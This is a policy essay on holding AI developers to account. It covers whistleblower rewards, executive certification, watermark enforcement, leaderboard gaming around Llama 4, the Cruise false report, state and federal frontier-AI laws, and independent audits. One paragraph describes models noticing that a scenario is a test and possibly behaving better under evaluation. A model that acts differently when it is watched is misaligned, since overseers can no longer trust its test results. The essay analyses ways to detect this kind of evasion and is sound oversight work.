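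Few people besides the engineers who use a bypass pipe know about it, so the US Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships lets a court give up to half of the fine to people whose information led to the conviction. In 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* left the ship in Britain and reported a bypass pipe to the British authorities. According to US prosecutors, other engineers had pumped clean seawater through the ship's monitoring equipment during a dump so that the digital record would show a legal discharge. In 2016 Princess Cruise Lines agreed to plead guilty and pay $40 million, and the court later awarded the engineer $1 million.

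The company then spent five years on probation, with independent inspections. In 2019 it paid another $20 million for breaking the terms, partly because it had secretly sent teams to prepare ships before the inspectors arrived. It paid $1 million for a second breach in 2022. Each penalty was smaller than the one before, though this may be fair because the probation breaches were less serious than the dumping.

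Much like a ship's engineer, the person who sets a watermark's strength or writes the rule for recognising auditors is one of a handful of people who would know about cheating, and a report from any one of them is enough to expose it. EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation since August 2026, but it doesn't require rewards. An award of 10% of a €300 million fine would be €30 million, probably more than an engineer would lose by leaving the industry. The possibility of such an award would make it riskier to secretly order someone to weaken the watermark.

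People in the shipping industry object that a reward can tempt a crew member to secretly collect evidence for an American port instead of telling the company, while the dumping continues. A rule for marks could reduce the award if the employee waited without a good reason, but leave it intact if the employee told the company first and it did nothing. The law also has to override confidentiality agreements, because an engineer would struggle to prove a settings change without showing the authority some internal records. Sending the evidence only to the authority would keep the key from becoming public.

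### What an executive should sign

Employees can report a lie, but somebody should also be answerable for it. Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of American listed companies to certify the companies' financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

An executive already signs for the EU's Code of Practice on marking, because the form requires a signatory with the authority to bind the company. The executive commits the company to the Code's measures but does not vouch for any test result. In a useful statement, the executive would confirm that the report covers every test the company ran, including those with poor results, that the public service uses the same settings as the test, and that nothing in the system treats testers differently from customers.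 Hyundai and Kia could not honestly have confirmed the first point, nor could Volkswagen have confirmed the last.

Criminal liability should apply only to someone who knew the statement was false. If an honest mistake could send an executive to prison, the company would fill the statement with so many qualifications that it would certify nothing. But under this rule, an executive could avoid liability by never asking whether the statement was true. The statement should therefore name the people who checked the settings, so that an executive who signs it has either received an answer from them or can be shown not to have asked.

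### What a developer has to repair

Developers should have a short deadline for fixing a faulty watermark because they can't repair text that people have already published, whereas a carmaker can recall a truck and change its software. Changing a watermark's strength setting takes minutes, but redesigning one that fails in Estonian may take months. In the meantime, the developer should have to tell people that its detector misses much Estonian text.

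The developer could also pay to reduce the harm it can't undo. Hino must fund a $155 million programme to offset its excess emissions, according to CBT News' *Hino Motors reaches $1.6B settlement*. A developer whose text carried only a faint mark for a year could pay for a separate detector tuned to text from that period, or reimburse newspapers and universities for the hours they spend checking text by other means.

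California's duty to correct also covers developers that license their models to others. If a developer knows that a licensee has changed the model so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair or withdraw the product, and the developer must report a licensee that does neither to the Attorney General. But the law expressly says that developers need not monitor their licensees, so a developer can avoid these duties by not checking. This weakens the rule where it is most needed, because Rijsbosch and colleagues found that marks were missing most often in apps built on other companies' models. The law should require developers to test a few licensees at random each month, which would be a modest duty, and should treat a notice from a researcher as knowledge.

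### Whether a code should protect the firms that follow it

Following the EU's Code is a recognised way for developers to demonstrate compliance and may reduce a fine. It does not give them the immunity from fines they would like, because a court could still find that a signatory broke the law. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not binding either, as Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes.

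There is a good case for a full shield, because it would persuade more companies to sign and let small companies follow a list of measures without hiring lawyers to interpret the words "effective" and "robust". But the Code sets no minimum detection rate, and the developer chooses many of its own tests. A developer could carry out every measure with a faint watermark, and a full shield would protect this kind of weakening, which is the hardest to prove.

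A better shield from fines would depend on what the developer did wrong. A signatory whose mark failed by accident could be exempt if it had already disclosed its settings to the authority and it repaired the mark on time. The protection would end when the authority notified the signatory of a failure, and it would never cover false reports or deliberate weakening of the mark. The shield could be stronger if the AI Office adopted a numerical test, as Measure 4.2 of the Code allows, because a developer that passed would show that its mark met a set standard.

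Signing a code can also create liability. Under EU consumer law, a company misleads its customers if it advertises that it follows a code and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in it, at least where this could affect what people buy. A consumer organisation could probably use this rule against a signatory that offers no free detector for images, because anyone can check whether one exists. It would struggle to enforce the promise of "low error rates", because the promise includes no figure to check.

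### Enforcement by December 2026

No EU authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50(2) yet, and no California official appears to have announced a lawsuit under the state's transparency law. The lack of EU fines isn't surprising, because the transition period for older systems has only just ended. The lack of a California lawsuit is more surprising, given the missing detectors that Indicator and WITNESS reported in August. A company that broke one requirement of the California law every day from 2 August to 5 December would owe $630,000 if a court counted one violation a day.

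California has since amended its law, and the changes took effect on 30 September, as soon as they passed, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law previously covered only companies with more than a million monthly users. Now anyone whose image, video or audio generator is publicly accessible in California must embed the hidden disclosure, as far as technically feasible, and offer a free tool for checking it. Developers no longer have to offer users a visible label, and they may send users to another company's checking tool. Using another company's tool could help a small developer, but a fault in one vendor's tool could affect many products.

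The penalty is still $5,000 a day whatever the developer's size, which is trivial for a large company. For a two-person start-up, which the law didn't cover until September, a year of violations would probably cost more than the company is worth, so a city attorney would have to decide whether to enforce the penalty in full. Systems that mainly assist disabled people are exempt until 2029, and a developer that falsely claims this exemption faces $50,000 a day, ten times the penalty for having no disclosure.

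## Applying the same checks to a developer's safety claims

Developers also test and report on the safety of their own models. A safety claim may be a statement, such as "this model refuses to help anybody make a nerve agent", or a test score. Customers, investors and regulators read these claims, so a developer has as much reason to overstate its model's safety as to overstate how well its mark works.

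Safety claims are harder to check than marks. A tester who generates 300 passages knows that all 300 should carry a mark, so every miss is a fault. People agree less on what counts as a safe answer to, for example, a question about medication doses. The worst failures may also be very rare, or happen inside the company, where no customer sees them. The developer may sell a different version from the one it tested. A chatbot's behaviour depends on the model, the filters, the tools the model may use and the instructions the developer adds to every conversation, and a change to any of these can make an accurate test result out of date.

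### Llama 4 and the public leaderboard

The best-documented case of a developer testing one version and releasing another involves a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard also known as LMArena, visitors type a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players from their game results.

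Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 with a leaderboard score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (quoted in Willison). The score put Meta just behind Google's best model, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then noticed that the version on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. The leaderboard version gave longer answers with more formatting and emoticons (The Decoder, 2025).

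Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and had optimised this one for chat. It had put "Experimental" in the entry's name, and heise online notes that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the organisers said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. They published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed their policy and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard. According to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, that version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which were not new.

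Outsiders could catch the difference because Maverick was an open model that anybody could run and compare. They would have had much less evidence if the model had run only on the developer's servers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the leaderboard's organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if no version is better than another. If 27 equally good versions each get a score with a random error of about 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average.

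Companies that enter more models also collect more of the visitors' questions, which they can use for training. When the researchers raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and entered private versions for the study. The organisers rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any company could submit more models and that scores for models the public can't use would mean little. That is a reasonable argument for not listing abandoned prototypes, but it doesn't deal with the inflated scores. The organisers could have addressed those by publishing how many versions were tested to get each one.

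A developer could do the same with a safety test. If a poor model has a one-in-ten chance of passing by luck, a developer that tries ten such versions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one pass to report. Singh, Nan and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently and to limit private versions, for example to three at a time. Publishing every score would suit safety reports well, but limiting versions would not, because a developer should test as many versions for safety as it can.

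### What Cruise left out of its report

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran her over and stopped. The taxi did not detect that she was underneath it, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to NHTSA, the car safety regulator. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, gives the prosecutors' account. In a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. That afternoon the company filed a written report that also left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA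 the full video the same day, but did not correct that report or the one it filed ten days after the crash.

Cruise admitted to filing a false report and paid a criminal fine of $500,000. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if it cooperated, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it every year for three years. They gave the company credit for publishing its internal investigation and parting with the employees responsible. Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, also reports a civil penalty of $1.5 million and says that California had revoked the company's licence. Cruise had also suspended its driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 cars to update their software. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, though it cited cost and competition. The two penalties totalled only $2 million, so the loss of the licence was almost certainly the heavier sanction.

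The form required a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash, so leaving out the dragging made the report false. Prosecutors didn't need to show that any sentence in it was untrue. They also had a video to compare it with. A developer's safety report usually has no such required contents, so the developer can leave out a bad test result without stating anything false.

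### State laws on disclosure and false statements

California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, made it the first American state to regulate developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must review it every year. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, how they manage them or whether they follow their own framework.

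The California Legislature softened the bill before passing it. It exempted false statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is fair, since models often surprise the people who build them, and the word "reasonable" should stop a developer from pleading ignorance when it chose not to run the tests. The legislature also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.01% of a $10 billion turnover. If an exaggerated claim earned a company of that size $50 million, it would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

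An early draft of California's law would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly chose to give the new auditing profession time to grow. The final law requires none, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. Each developer therefore writes its own framework, judges its own compliance and reports the result. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are hard to violate.

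New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to write detailed rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act lost its audit requirement before it was finalized, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from the original $10 million and $30 million reported in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

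### Federal bills and Amodei's proposal

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with the White House in September 2026. In December the companies agreed on dates. Each must hire an external auditor by 31 December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company picks its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system, but the law there at least required a yearly report.

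Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. The strongest is the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who tests or audits | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | The developer | Seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | The developer | Seek $1 million, then $3 million |
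| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor the company hires | No penalty |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Set standards and block a release |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Violations would carry civil penalties, and states could set stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and by then developers will have replaced every model now on sale. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January,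 but one academic interviewed for *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expects President Trump to veto any such bill.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has also called for binding rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles, two of which concern outside checks. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block a model after a defined procedure. Companies would also have to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to their safety work. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. Amodei argues that the rules should be binding because one careless company can put the public at risk even if the others behave well.

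Anthropic's earlier framework, from June 2026, dealt with the auditor's incentives. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised a draft bill that the company was circulating in October as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Amodei's November principles go further than the draft bill because they include a power to block models, but they are an outline, not draft legislation.

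### Whether the rules favour companies already ahead

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI riskier but objects to Amodei's role in shaping the rules. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Whatever its motives, a company in that position gains if the rules keep every company in its current position.

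The cost of complying with rules can be enough to favour large companies. An audit priced at $5 million is 0.05% of turnover for a company with $10 billion and half the turnover of one with $10 million. Rules can also favour large companies if the authority builds its tests around the leading companies' methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that an OpenAI proposal described the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Developers would be writing the test themselves if they left those parts blank and then supplied the experts to fill them in.

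The $500 million revenue threshold in both state laws addresses much of the complaint about cost. California requires only a simpler transparency report from smaller frontier developers. However, a small company with a very capable model can do as much damage as a large one. For such a company, a common audit fund like the one proposed earlier for marks would be better than an exemption. The complaint is strongest against the MONITOR Act, because a start-up could run out of money while waiting for approval, before it can compete.

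Informal testing favoured large companies too. On the leaderboard, developers of closed models received 61.4% of the data, and only a few companies knew they could test in private. Published rules at least let a small developer see what it has to do.

### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

After Llama 4, this is the most obvious check to require, and it needs few changes from the check for marks. Before a test, the developer would file a hash of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), along with its standing instructions, filters and settings. As with a mark's settings, the hash can't show which version answers customers, so the auditor should also send the same prompts to the filed version and, through ordinary accounts, to the public service.

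Suppose the filed version gives a dangerous answer to 10 of 1,000 prompts and the public service gives one to 30. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 comparisons. The developer might have an innocent explanation, such as having compressed the model to run faster, but it would have to give that explanation and retest the compressed version.

Developers change their products too often for a full audit each time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that every audit finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change. Under that rule, a safety score on a developer's website would stop being valid once its conditions changed. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and software would monitor smaller changes in between.

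### Tests without notice, and evaluators inside

Unannounced tests are only partly suited to checking safety claims. An official with an ordinary account can find out how a chatbot responds to requests for dangerous help. But the developer will, rightly, block an account that keeps asking how to make a nerve agent, and may report its owner to the police. Testers therefore need legal protection, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for good-faith safety research, provided auditors follow established practice.

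The model itself may also recognise a test. Evaluators have seen models remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test would have the same effect as Volkswagen's software, even though nobody wrote a defeat device. Testers can reduce the problem by using prompts that resemble real conversations, but can't be sure they have removed it.

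Customer accounts don't give access to the models that a company uses only internally, which may be its most capable. California receives summaries of the risk assessments for these models but keeps them confidential. Evaluators inside the company could test the models and also read the results that the developer left out of its report. Their weakness is that they work beside the people they assess and lose their access if the company ends the arrangement. A law should let only the authority remove them. The SAFE AI Act would probably achieve this by using government evaluators, but the government would then have to hire people whom developers can pay far more.

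### What an outside audit could establish

Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on secure access to non-public information. An auditor would examine the whole company, including internal use of its models, protection against theft and how managers make safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss dangers elsewhere.

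They propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. This is the best anyone does today, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second level, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material and depend less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So the auditors six companies are about to hire can't promise to detect a determined fraud, and their reports should state the level they reached.

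Outside testers currently have little independence. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses confidential information. Their remedies include disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, a problem that Gujarat solved for factory audits with a central fund. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that can revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that inspects company accountants.

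Several of the paper's many co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain business from compulsory audits. That is a reason to scrutinise the paper's estimates of how quickly the auditing profession can grow, though its call for an outside body to judge auditors runs against these organisations' interest.

### Claims precise enough to be false

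A ban on false statements works only if someone can show that a statement is false. A court couldn't test "We take safety seriously", but it could test "The version now in service gave usable instructions in 2 of 5,000 attempts, in tests that ended on 3 March". A law could therefore require a safety report to state the versions tested, the number of attempts, every result, who ran the tests and what changed afterwards. Leaving out a bad result would then make the report false, as it did when Cruise left out the dragging.

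The developer could also register each safety test before running it, with a hash of the plan and an outside timestamp. An auditor who found ten registered tests and one published result would know to ask for the other nine. As with marks, the law should penalise concealment much more heavily than a poor result, so that developers still have a reason to look for problems. California's maximum penalty of $1 million makes concealment cheap.

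### Pass marks and random samples

A pass mark works for watermarks, where a 5% miss rate is tolerable, but it works poorly for dangerous requests because the person asking can try again. If a model refuses 95% of attempts to obtain instructions for a weapon, and each attempt is independent, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of success. A fixed test also encourages developers to train their models for it, and the leaderboard data suggest how large the effect can be. A regulator can still set firm requirements for things that are either present or absent, such as a working channel for reporting incidents or proof that the deployed version is the one tested.

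Random sampling does not work for rare harms. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a spot check of 300 will almost certainly miss it, while a service with a billion conversations a week will produce about 100 cases. Testers have to search for such failures by having experts attack the model. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than a clean random sample is for a mark, because the testers may have missed the right attack.

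Incident reports fill part of the gap because they come from all of a model's use, not just a sample. The California Assembly weakened this source by narrowing some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. When a harm almost never happens, most of the evidence comes from near misses. Developers keep records of near misses in their logs, as Cruise had its video, and an evaluator with access to the logs could compare them with what the company reported.
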